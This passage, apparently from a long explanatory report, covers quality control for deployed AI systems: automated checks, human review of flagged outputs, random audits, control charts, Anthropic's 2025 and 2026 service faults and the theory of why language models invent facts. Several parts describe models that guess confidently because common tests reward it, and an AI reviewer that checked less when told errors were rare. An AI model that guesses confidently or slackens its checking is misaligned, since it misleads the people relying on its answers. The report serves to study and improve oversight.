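In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, MEDIC made a suggestion in about 80% of cases (the company rounded this to the nearest 20%). A comparison model trained on 1.5 million directions produced 1.51 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC overall, but only 0.58 times as many in the cases where MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC produced fewer overall because it left the difficult prescriptions to technicians, while the comparison model made suggestions for those too, with misleadingly high confidence.

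Once the system was in use, there were 33% fewer near misses involving directions than with the pharmacy's previous software. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Near misses include only errors that a pharmacist noticed, so the number would also fall if pharmacists became less attentive.

A second function compares the technician's text with the doctor's and flags differences. It flagged 95.1% of past near misses, but pharmacists had already caught all of these. The Bellvitge laboratory had likewise caught its 43 errors before it tested its new limits. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that the function performed differently in use, and attribute this to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

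Later work has kept pharmacists involved. Amazon says a pharmacist still reviews every prescription. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review from August 2026, considers narrow tasks such as screening directions more practical than leaving drug-safety judgements to a model. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, from September 2026, cites a trial by Ong and colleagues in which a model and a human reviewer together detected more medication errors than either alone.

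Drug companies have to process reports of suspected side effects, which arrive in many languages. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), Hakim, Painter and colleagues tested three checks on a model that translates Japanese reports into English. The work was a proof of concept that used data from the drug company GSK, which also funded it.

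The first check uses dictionaries to find drug names in the original and the translation, and holds the report if a name appears in only one of them. In 20 randomly selected cases, it caught every drug name that the model had invented. It missed some misspellings because the misspelled name wasn't in the dictionary and the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the translation. The method worked less well for side effects, which it often failed to match even in translations by people, so it would raise many false alarms.

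The second check measures how much a document differs from earlier reports, to keep out unsuitable material. Its AUC was 0.80 in a test with 25 unsuitable texts, most of them Wikipedia articles. The third uses the model's uncertainty about each word. Translations that experts judged clinically accurate had higher average uncertainty than inaccurate ones, so a rule that held the most uncertain translations would have tended to hold the better ones. The translation model was small and old, and newer models may behave differently. An organisation should still test an uncertainty score on its own data before using it to choose what people review.

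### Invoices, forms and company rules

*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice system that had processed 955 documents in production by January 2026. The system checks sums, date order, tax rates and currency codes, and sends a document to a person if a check fails or the model's confidence is below a threshold, typically 80% to 90%. Only 3% of documents had to go through older software or a manual web portal. The other 97% include invoices that people reviewed within the system, so fewer than 97% were released automatically.

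On a test set of 100 documents, the model alone extracted every required field correctly in 60%. Better preparation of the documents raised this to 90%, the automated checks to 92.5% and human corrections to 98.5%. People thus corrected about four fifths of the documents that were still faulty after the automated checks. A review took about 45 seconds, compared with 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand. When the arithmetic checks pass, the software raises its confidence in those fields almost to certainty, which makes review less likely. This is risky because the checks also pass when an error leaves the sums intact.

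In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore bank OCBC combine three kinds of evidence about each field read from a document: whether the text is legible, whether the value is in the usual place on the page, and whether it satisfies content rules and matches a second model's answer. They use documents with known answers to choose a threshold to keep the error rate among released fields below a target. With a target of 10%, the software released 49% to 72% of fields in three public datasets, but no more than 7% when it used only the models' own confidence.

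A 10% target is loose for a bank. Of 1,000 fields, the software would release 490 to 720, and up to 10% of those, or 49 to 72 fields, could be wrong. The bank can choose a stricter target, but then people have to review more fields.

Other systems hold back similar shares of their outputs. *SAGE* (2026) describes software that turns company guidelines into rules a computer can apply. A first check, mainly of structure, passed 99.1% of 3,896 rules. A second check, which scores their quality, approved 71.4% and sent 28.6% to people. It rejected none, because the designers wanted people to decide all uncertain cases. About 3.2% of all the extracted rules were invented, but this figure doesn't show how many of those the second check approved.

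*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of about 7,000 checks on application data needed no human intervention. That 76% includes checks with obviously wrong results, such as a misplaced digit. Researchers calculated the figure afterwards, when they knew which results were correct. This information isn't available while software is in use, so the software could not safely release the same 76%.

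### Retry, refuse or pass to a person

When a check flags an output, software can withhold it, send it to a person or ask the model to try again. As the retry calculation showed, repeated attempts also give undetectable errors more chances to pass. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, compared these options for medical advice from language models. Their software applies five groups of rules, including rules on the answer's format, its completeness and what the model may decide by itself. If an answer fails, the software tells the model what to repair. If the repair also fails, the software replaces the answer with a message referring the case to a clinician.

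When an answer had the right format but broke a rule about content, repair succeeded 75% to 96% of the time for three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen 7B, a small model, often produced answers that the software could not read, and fewer than 10% of its repairs succeeded.

With referral to a clinician, at most 6% of the answers that users received broke a rule, whichever model wrote them, but users received fewer than half of Qwen 7B's answers, compared with over 99% of Sonnet's. When the team switched referral off, so that users received the unrepaired answers, 44% to 50% of Qwen's answers broke a rule, compared with at most 1.5% of Sonnet's. A low error rate among released answers can therefore mean either that the model rarely breaks the rules or that many of its answers are referred to clinicians.

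Refusing to answer also has a drawback. One emergency physician reviewed 20 cases in which the software had intercepted an answer and replaced it with another message. The physician rated none of the replacement messages harmful but found that all of them lacked critical information. A patient with an urgent problem would still need someone to respond quickly.

### How people review AI outputs

Human review removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for writing medical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

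In other settings, people catch far fewer errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, whether the AI rating was correct (17%) or wrong (21%).

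A physician's experience may also affect whether they catch errors in AI drafts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which described procedures that nobody had performed. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single error is too little evidence to establish a pattern.

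The most detailed evidence on flags comes from advertising. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied how a company's reviewers checked AI-generated video ads for faults such as a suitcase with a misplaced wheel. AI judges flagged possible faults, and the reviewers accepted or rejected each flag and added any faults the judges missed.

| Product faults, same 60 ads | Flags visible | Flags hidden |
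|---|---|---|
| Scenes marked wrong by reviewers | 58% | 26% |
| Scenes marked wrong by one person who did both reviews | 57% | 19% |
| Median time per ad | 4.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

The flags clearly changed what people reported, but some of the extra marks may have been wrong. Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products, whereas only 46% of its flags were correct on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the flags. Agarwaal and colleagues think the ads in the main study contained more faults, which would explain part of the difference, but they can't rule out that reviewers trusted the judge too much. Reviewers did, however, reject 153 of 187 flags for mispronounced words.

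Few reviewers marked the faults that the judge had not flagged. In scenes that several people reviewed, only one person marked the fault in 26 of 29 unflagged cases (90%), compared with 30 of 260 flagged cases (12%). This fits with people relaxing when they see no flag, but unflagged faults may also be harder to see, and some of the single marks may be mistakes. A direct test would compare how often the same people find the same unflagged faults with and without flags elsewhere in the ad.

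One reviewer's attention also faded when flags were hidden. The share of scenes this person marked fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 21% in the middle 20 and 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags visible, the share stayed between 50% and 61%. Flags may therefore keep reviewers alert, but the company still asks about every kind of fault in every ad. The judge had not flagged the script in 60 of the 88 reviews where people found a problem with it, so asking about the script only when the judge flagged it would have dropped the question from those 60 reviews.

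Expectations about error rates can also affect review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company accounts by looking up individual figures. When told that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true share was 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer look-ups per draft. In a related test with a fixed number of look-ups, it caught 32% of planted errors with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment doesn't show how people behave, but laboratory staff also investigate alerts less often when those alerts rarely reveal a problem.

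### Auditing the outputs that pass

Counting the errors that every layer missed requires examining outputs that passed. The physician in the study by Wu and colleagues did this for 30 answers from a large model, Llama 70B. None of the answers released from that model violated the software's rules, but the physician rated five of the 30 as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. All five contained errors of medical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result, which the rules did not cover. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share of potentially harmful answers could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

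An audit can also reveal where missed errors come from. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) reports an audit of a system that extracts the financial limits in loan agreements from company filings. In 220 sampled filings, four language models had all found no limit, so a check for agreement between the models would have passed every one. When a language model read the complete filings, it found a limit in 16 of them (7%). All 16 errors came from a single rule in the software that the four models shared, so better models would not have corrected them.

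*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar problem in the American food-assistance programme. When the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged rose from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met their error target rose from 17 to 21. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 25 met the target even with the AI flagging only 60% of detectable errors.

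A useful audit of passed outputs could work like this:

1. List all outputs that passed every check in a given period.
2. Let a computer choose a random sample. If reviewers choose, they may prefer short or interesting cases.
3. Have a person do the task from the source document without seeing the AI's answer, and compare the two afterwards. Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, recommend giving a sample of tasks to both the system and a human assessor in drug manufacturing.
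4. Ask a second person to settle any differences, since the first may be the one who is wrong.
5. Record how serious each error is and which check might have caught it.

Reviewing a random sample of outputs matters more than reviewing a large share of them. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes, or 4.7%. A sample of that size can give a good estimate of the quality of all the notes, but only if the notes were chosen at random rather than by the physicians.

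The necessary sample size depends on how low an error rate the organisation wants to demonstrate. If a share p of passed outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a sample of about 3/p. If the audit does find errors, it needs a larger sample to support the same conclusion:

| To show with 95% confidence that fewer than | No errors found | One error | Two errors |
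|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 are wrong | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 200 are wrong | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 1 in 1,000 are wrong | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |

The organisation should fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

Screening each output also requires deciding what counts as one output. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had two doctors check each of 12,999 sentences in AI-written medical notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of sentences, including 0.65% where it could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so there was about one of these more serious inventions for every five notes. To estimate how many patients are at risk, reviewers should therefore sample whole notes and count those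 with serious inventions.

For the colonoscopy system, suppose the hospital expects about 0.6% of the passed intervals to be wrong and wants to know the share to within 0.3 percentage points. It needs

n = 1.96² × 0.006 × 0.994 / 0.003² ≈ 2,550 records.

This takes about 640 hours, compared with 29,500 hours for all the records, if manual work takes 15 minutes per record, as Mohapatra and colleagues assume.

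If reviewers found 15 errors in a sample of 2,500 passed records, the estimated number of errors in all passed records would be about 700. Assuming that field validation and anomaly detection had caught about 130 errors, as their approximate rates suggest, their combined detection rate would be 130 / (130 + 700), or about 16%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the rate could be between 10% and 25%. The hospital could learn more from the same number of records by drawing more of them from letters that mention several procedures, where the model is more likely to confuse the intervals. It would then have to weight the results by how common such letters are.

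## Fixed test cases and control charts for a running AI system

An audit of released outputs takes time, and an AI system can get worse between audits. Laboratories have the same problem with analysers, so they measure control samples regularly. The AI counterpart is the fixed test case, an input with a known acceptable output. An organisation runs a set of these cases on a schedule, scores the outputs and plots the scores on a control chart. A drop in the scores suggests that the system has changed, but it doesn't show which of the day's real outputs are wrong.

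An AI system's outputs can change even when the model stays the same. The cause may be a new instruction to the model, a different server or a fault in the software that fetches documents. A supplier may change the instruction or the server without telling its customers.

### Choosing and scoring the cases

Scoring is easy if the output is a number or a category. For example, an invoice with a known total can go through the system every morning, and software can compare the result with that total. For free text, a person or another model has to judge each answer. If the supplier updates the judging model, scores can change even though the system under test hasn't. Having the judge rescore the same set of old answers each time can reveal this, because a change in their scores means the judge has changed.

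The set should include cases that the system only just gets right, because it can deteriorate a good deal before it fails very easy ones. The cases also have to take the same route as real requests, including the same instructions and servers, or they will miss faults there.

A test case is a weaker standard than a control sample in one respect. Li and Plebani (2026) point out in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that even a carefully curated dataset is not a certified reference material. Documented calibrations can link a reference material's value to a recognised standard, with a stated uncertainty at every step, but the right answer to a test case often rests on the judgement of a few experts. If those experts are wrong, an improved model may score lower.

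### Limits for a daily pass rate

Suppose a system runs 200 test cases a day and normally passes 95% of them. If each case passes or fails independently, the standard deviation of the daily pass rate is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 1.54 percentage points.

A lower limit three standard deviations below the mean is 95 − 3 × 1.54, or about 90.4%. Passing 180 cases or fewer therefore triggers an alarm. If nothing were wrong, this would happen on 0.27% of days, or about once a year. The next table gives some points on the power curve.

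| True pass rate | Chance of an alarm on a given day |
|---|---|
| 95% (no change) | 0.3% |
| 93% | 7% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 88% | 84% |

A sudden fall to 88% will probably raise an alarm on the first day, but a fall to 93% will take two weeks on average to raise one. Rules for gradual change help here, as the Westgard rules do in the laboratory. If the system passes 93%, 92.5%, 93% and 92% on four successive days, no score is near the 90.4% limit, but all four are more than one standard deviation below the mean, which breaks the 4-1s rule. Another option is to chart the seven-day average. With 1,400 results, the standard deviation falls to 0.58 points and the limit rises to about 93.3%. A full week at a true rate of 93% would then raise an alarm about 64% of the time.

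### Why repeating the same cases changes the limits

These calculations treat each day's cases as a new random sample, but a fixed set contains the same 200 cases every day. Suppose 188 always pass, eight always fail and four pass half the time. The mean is still 95%, but only the four uncertain cases vary, so the standard deviation is one case, or 0.5 points. The lower limit should be 93.5%. A fall to 92% would be six standard deviations below the mean, but a chart with the textbook limit of 90.4% would usually miss it.

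Shared causes, by contrast, make the score vary more than the formula predicts. If 30 cases need a web search and the search service is down for a few minutes, all 30 may fail together. It is therefore better to calculate the limits from several weeks of the working system's scores, much as laboratories measure a control material many times before they set its limits.

Reusing the same cases lets each one serve as its own control. Suppose the system passed 190 cases yesterday and 182 today. Today's score of 91% is above the textbook limit, but if eight cases changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, chance is an unlikely explanation. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all eight would go from pass to fail only once in 256 times.

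Repeating a fixed set of test cases doesn't make the set more representative. A pass rate of 95% on 200 randomly chosen cases is compatible with a true rate of about 92% to 98% on all cases of that kind, and running the same cases for a month doesn't narrow that range. Developers may also adjust the system until it passes the known cases, which raises the score without improving its other work. An organisation can keep some cases hidden from developers and replace a few at a time. It should run old and new cases side by side for a while, as laboratories do with a new lot of control material.

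### Control samples for medical prediction models

Van Rossum and colleagues proposed a version of this method for hospital algorithms in June 2026, in *Scenario-based multi-parametric QC*. Their example is mSTOP, a model that predicts which lung cancer patients will not respond to immunotherapy, with or without chemotherapy. It appears to build on an earlier model, STOP. Van Delft, Schuurbiers and colleagues say in *Tumour markers in lung cancer* that six weeks after treatment begins, STOP can identify patients who get no lasting benefit from it. *External validation of a serum tumor marker algorithm* describes a test of STOP on 242 patients, using three blood tumour markers, CYFRA, CEA and NSE.

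According to the medical education site Omnicuris, the scenarios come from the model's original clinical validation studies. Software runs them automatically and compares both the inputs and the output with values specified in advance, to test the hospital's data systems as well as the algorithm. For example, if a marker value of 3.3 reaches the model as 33, the input comparison fails, which points to a fault in the data link. If the inputs match but the prediction differs, someone has probably changed the model or its software. A model of this type normally gives exactly the same output for the same input, so the allowed difference can be tiny.

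The Omnicuris summary does not report how many faults the method detected or how many false alarms it raised. Even a perfect match would show only that the software calculates as it did during validation. Its predictions could still have become less accurate because treatments or patients have changed.

A scenario that begins with stored numbers also can't reveal a fault in the blood measurement. A laboratory can test the whole chain by measuring control plasma and feeding the results to the model. Eisenhofer, Peitzsch and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of steroidomics-based machine learning for diagnosis of primary aldosteronism*, did this with a model that calculates the probability of primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands release too much aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure. In seven sets of control plasma, the model's score had an average coefficient of variation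 of 2.5%, compared with 12.0% for the seven steroids used to calculate it.

They also took three blood specimens from each of 77 patients on different days. The score again varied much less than the measurements that doctors would otherwise use:

| Quantity | Variation within a patient |
|---|---|
| Model's score | 7% |
| 18-hydroxycortisol | 25% |
| 18-oxocortisol | 36% |
| Aldosterone | 38% |
| Ratio of aldosterone to renin | 46% |

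When two laboratories analysed 47 duplicate specimens, their scores agreed very well, with negligible bias. Combining several measurements probably averages out some of their scatter. The scale may also reduce variation in high scores, since a probability can't exceed 100%. On the logistic curve, a common scale for such scores, a change in the evidence that raises a probability from 50% to 73% would raise one of 98.2% only to 99.3%. The low average could therefore hide larger variation in borderline patients, for whom the score matters most.

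A stable score is good for patients, but it may barely change when one steroid measurement drifts by 10%, so the laboratory still needs a control chart for each steroid. Low variation also doesn't show that the scores are right, just as repeatability doesn't show that the language models' reference intervals are right.

The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), an American professional society, recommends this kind of monitoring in its 2026 statement *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*. ADLM asks laboratories and other healthcare organisations to monitor AI continuously. It likens this to routine quality control and to proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends the same specimens to many laboratories and compares their results. It notes that even an unchanged model can become less accurate when instruments or patients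 change. ADLM also wants Congress to extend the existing law on laboratory quality to AI, and developers to give laboratories the data they need to test a model themselves. The statement covers prediction and classification from laboratory data but not generative AI.

A longer policy report, ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, also calls for external quality assessment of AI and says many healthcare organisations lack the infrastructure for continuous monitoring. Feng, Phillips and colleagues had earlier proposed that hospitals create dedicated units to do this monitoring. Neither association document presents evidence on how many faults it would catch.

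### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, is the most detailed public account of a language model getting worse in service. Users of the Claude models began to report poorer answers in early August. The company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and opened an investigation only in late August. It found three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models.

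The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. These servers gave worse answers. The fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but on 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. For some users this happened many times, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The share of affected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

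The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who wrote in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely next tokens. The bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, so that the most likely token could disappear. A workaround from December 2024 had concealed the bug until late August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests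 to other models. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the decline. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a task could still succeed. The faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change made that day. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

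The chart with 200 daily cases would probably have missed the first fault too. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, fewer than two cases a day would go to the wrong server, and even if they all failed, the pass rate would fall only from 95% to 94.2%. With 16% misrouted, the pass rate would fall to 92.6% if those cases failed 20% of the time instead of 5%, still well above the limit of 90.4%. If follow-up requests from the test program also went to the same server, most of the set could be affected on one day and none on the next.

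A simple output rule could have caught many of the stray characters. Software can flag an answer that contains Thai script when the user wrote in English and did not ask for a translation, and it can run code through a parser to find syntax errors. A rule applied to every answer can detect much rarer faults than a fixed set of test cases can. Suppose a service gives 100,000 English answers an hour and ten normally contain unexpected characters. The upper control limit is then about 20. A fault that adds such characters to two more answers in every 10,000 would raise the count to about 30 and almost certainly trigger an alarm within the hour. A run of 200 test cases would have only a 4% chance of including an answer affected by the fault.

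The same rule would not catch a misrouted request if the answer was fluent but less intelligent, or a missing token if the model replaced it with another ordinary word. To catch such faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from faulty ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added tests for unexpected characters before each release.

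### Similar incidents in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product, none of them in the models:

- On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it introduced a change that should have removed old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on removing it at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.
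- On 16 April it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. This made its programming worse, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

At first, the company did not reproduce the problems in its own use or its evaluations. The second fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only after a long pause, so a test with a single question could not trigger it. An unrelated change had also hidden the fault in most of the sessions that staff tested.

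The 100-word instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. When engineers later removed instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a drop of 3%. If this means three percentage points, the chart with 200 cases would have an 18% chance of detecting it on any one day. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 1,100 cases. Anthropic has since said it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to these instructions and have more staff use the exact version the public gets.

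A much cruder fault affected xAI's chatbot Grok in August 2026. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes a user who asked for a PDF and received paragraphs of unrelated words, beginning "match it without your and they two for planets". The company called it a rare, temporary glitch and pointed out that its status page showed all services working. Some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page, but TechCrunch journalists could not reproduce the fault.

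The status page may have tracked only whether the servers replied. A rule for foreign characters or misspellings would also have missed the problem, since the words were ordinary English. A small language model would give such a string a far lower probability than almost any normal sentence, so a limit on that probability should catch it. McKay (2026), in *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, also mentions a user who found that Grok's source links led to unrelated research sites, a symptom that needs a different check.

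### Charts without known answers

Organisations can also chart properties of real outputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. For a language model, these might be the average answer length, the share of requests it refuses or the share of answers that fail a format check. For a medical model, they might be the average predicted risk and the share of patients above the alert threshold. Li and Plebani recommend checking whether the input data have changed and whether more values are missing, and treating excessive alerts and frequent overrides by staff as warning signs. A missing data feed can be dangerous if the software fills the gaps with normal values, because patients may then appear healthier than they are.

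The main difficulty is that a change in the users can look like a change in the model. Suppose a chatbot's answers average 500 words for programming questions and 100 words for everything else. If programming questions rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the average length rises from 180 to 260 words, even though the model hasn't changed. Separate charts for the two groups would show no change.

Laboratories also have this problem with moving averages of patients' results. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad note that these averages can shift because of factors such as season, patients' ages, referral patterns and the mix of inpatients and outpatients. Machine-learning methods can adjust for some of these factors, but may also learn patterns specific to one laboratory.

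Fixed test cases help show whether a change in the refusal rate comes from the users or the system. If refusals double among real requests but stay the same on the fixed cases, the users have probably changed, but if refusals rise in both, the system has probably changed. Where privacy rules allow, the organisation can also rerun a sample of last month's requests through today's system.

Charts with a lot of data need limits based on the variation seen in past data. With a million requests a day and a refusal rate of 2%, the formula for independent cases gives a standard deviation of 0.014 percentage points. Ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends could easily exceed three standard deviations, so the chart would raise alarms all the time.

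Charts of real data can find faults that fixed inputs can't. Su and colleagues report that, during routine use at their hospital, a batch of NSE results was too high because staff had separated the blood cells from the liquid too late. In this single incident, the chart based on a neural network gave a warning one day earlier than the ordinary moving average. NSE is also one of the three markers in the test of the STOP lung cancer model, so false NSE results could distort such a model's predictions while every stored scenario still gave the expected output.

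A control chart can look normal even when individual outputs are wrong. If a software fault gave each patient the risk predicted for the next patient on the list, the average predicted risk and the number of alerts would stay the same.

### When staff decisions become the reference data

Many organisations measure accuracy by comparing a model's outputs with what staff finally recorded. This is convenient, but staff usually see the model's output before they decide. If they accept a wrong output, it goes into the record and then counts as correct. The measured accuracy therefore depends on how carefully people review the outputs:

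| Model's true accuracy | Share of errors that staff correct | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | 90% |
| 90% | Half | 95% |
| 90% | One in ten | 99% |
| 80% | One in ten | 98% |

In the third row, the chart improves because reviewers have become careless. In the last row, the model makes twice as many errors, but the measured accuracy falls by only one point. A fall in the number of overrides could likewise mean that the model has improved or that reviewers are missing more errors. If the organisation then trains the next model on these records, the new model will learn the old one's uncorrected errors.

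Predictions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a serious infection. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 fall ill instead of 40. The model now seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. Someone who recalibrates it on these data will lower the predictions for similar patients, who may then go untreated. If doctors end immunotherapy whenever a model like mSTOP predicts no response, they will never learn which of those patients would have responded.

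An organisation can avoid the first problem by reviewing cases blind, as in the audit of passed outputs, and counting only those cases in the accuracy chart. Reviewing 20 cases a day would give a sample of 600 in a month, enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about 2.4 percentage points. The second problem is harder, because withholding a prediction or a treatment to obtain clean data may harm patients. Hospitals can at least record which patients were treated after an alert and analyse them separately, but doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so the untreated patients are not a fair comparison.

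## Invented references and other errors that read well

A language model can write a false statement that looks exactly like a true one without anyone intending to deceive. In pretraining, its main training, it learns from a huge collection of text what is likely to be written. A reference to a psychology article usually has a few surnames, a year, a title and a journal. The model can learn this form from thousands of examples without having seen the article a sentence should cite. If it fills in likely names and a likely title, the reference looks normal but the article may not exist.

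### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this into a mathematical argument. They imagine a test in which a program sees plausible statements, half of them true and half of them false ones picked at random, and has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as such a program. Software looks up the probability that the model gives a statement and calls it true if the probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They then prove that

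share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of the test it gets wrong − V/E − δ.

V is the number of possible true statements, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold as the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

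In the proof, twice the test error equals the share of false statements above the threshold plus the share of real text below it. Each false statement above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/E, so these statements make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of all false statements. A calibrated model writes statements below the threshold about as often as they occur in real text. True statements can account for at most V/E of that output, so nearly all of it is false.

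Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80 people out of 100 and knows nothing about the other 20. For each of those 20, it gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the software calls every date false. It is therefore wrong about the true dates, which make up half of the questions on those 20 people, or 10% of the test. By the formula, at least 19.7% of the birthdays the model writes will be wrong. The actual figure is almost exactly 20%, because its random guesses for the 20 people are nearly always wrong.

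The number of such gaps depends on how often facts appear in the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed, using the share of observations that occur only once. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gives references to non-existent articles as an example. The guarantee is only useful with a lot of data, because one of its correction terms is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or 12 percentage points for a million examples and 0.5 for a billion.

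This limits how much the model that wrote an answer can help in checking it. In the birthday example, the model gives the true date the same probability as each of the 364 false ones, so no threshold on that probability can separate them. The model's guesses do vary, and agreement checks rely on this. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. But a reader normally sees only one guess. A register of births would show whether the date is right, and the theorem doesn't rule out a check that uses one.

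Kalai and colleagues reject the claim, made by several researchers, that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never invent anything. Such a program would be a poor model of ordinary text, so its δ would be large and the formula would not require it to make errors. The theorem therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining. Companies train their models further before release, partly to reduce such errors, and the theorem does not explain why so many remain.

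### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute this mainly to how tests are scored. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Suppose a model can answer six questions out of ten correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores seven on average if it guesses and six if it answers "I don't know", so a developer who picks the version with the best score will pick the one that guesses.

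They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, an answer then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper gives two, but its formula gives three.) The model that guesses now scores 7 − 3 × 3 = −2, while the one that answers "I don't know" still scores six.

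The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the theorem. The calculation shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how many of the errors in today's models come from that reward. Changing the scores helps only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. The small model for Apple devices described earlier was highly confident even when it was wrong, so a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped few of its errors. A chatbot that often declines to answer may also lose users to one that guesses, whatever the tests reward.

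Users can also create this incentive. Asking for a literature review with at least 20 references discourages a model from replying that it can supply only 12.

### References from GPT-4o

References make a good test case because anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a publication exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in June 2025 for six short literature reviews, one general and one specialised for each of three mental disorders. Each review had to include at least 20 references. The team used plain requests, as a busy researcher might, and gave the model no papers to draw on. They then searched several databases for every reference and, if they found nothing, looked through the journal issue where it should have appeared.

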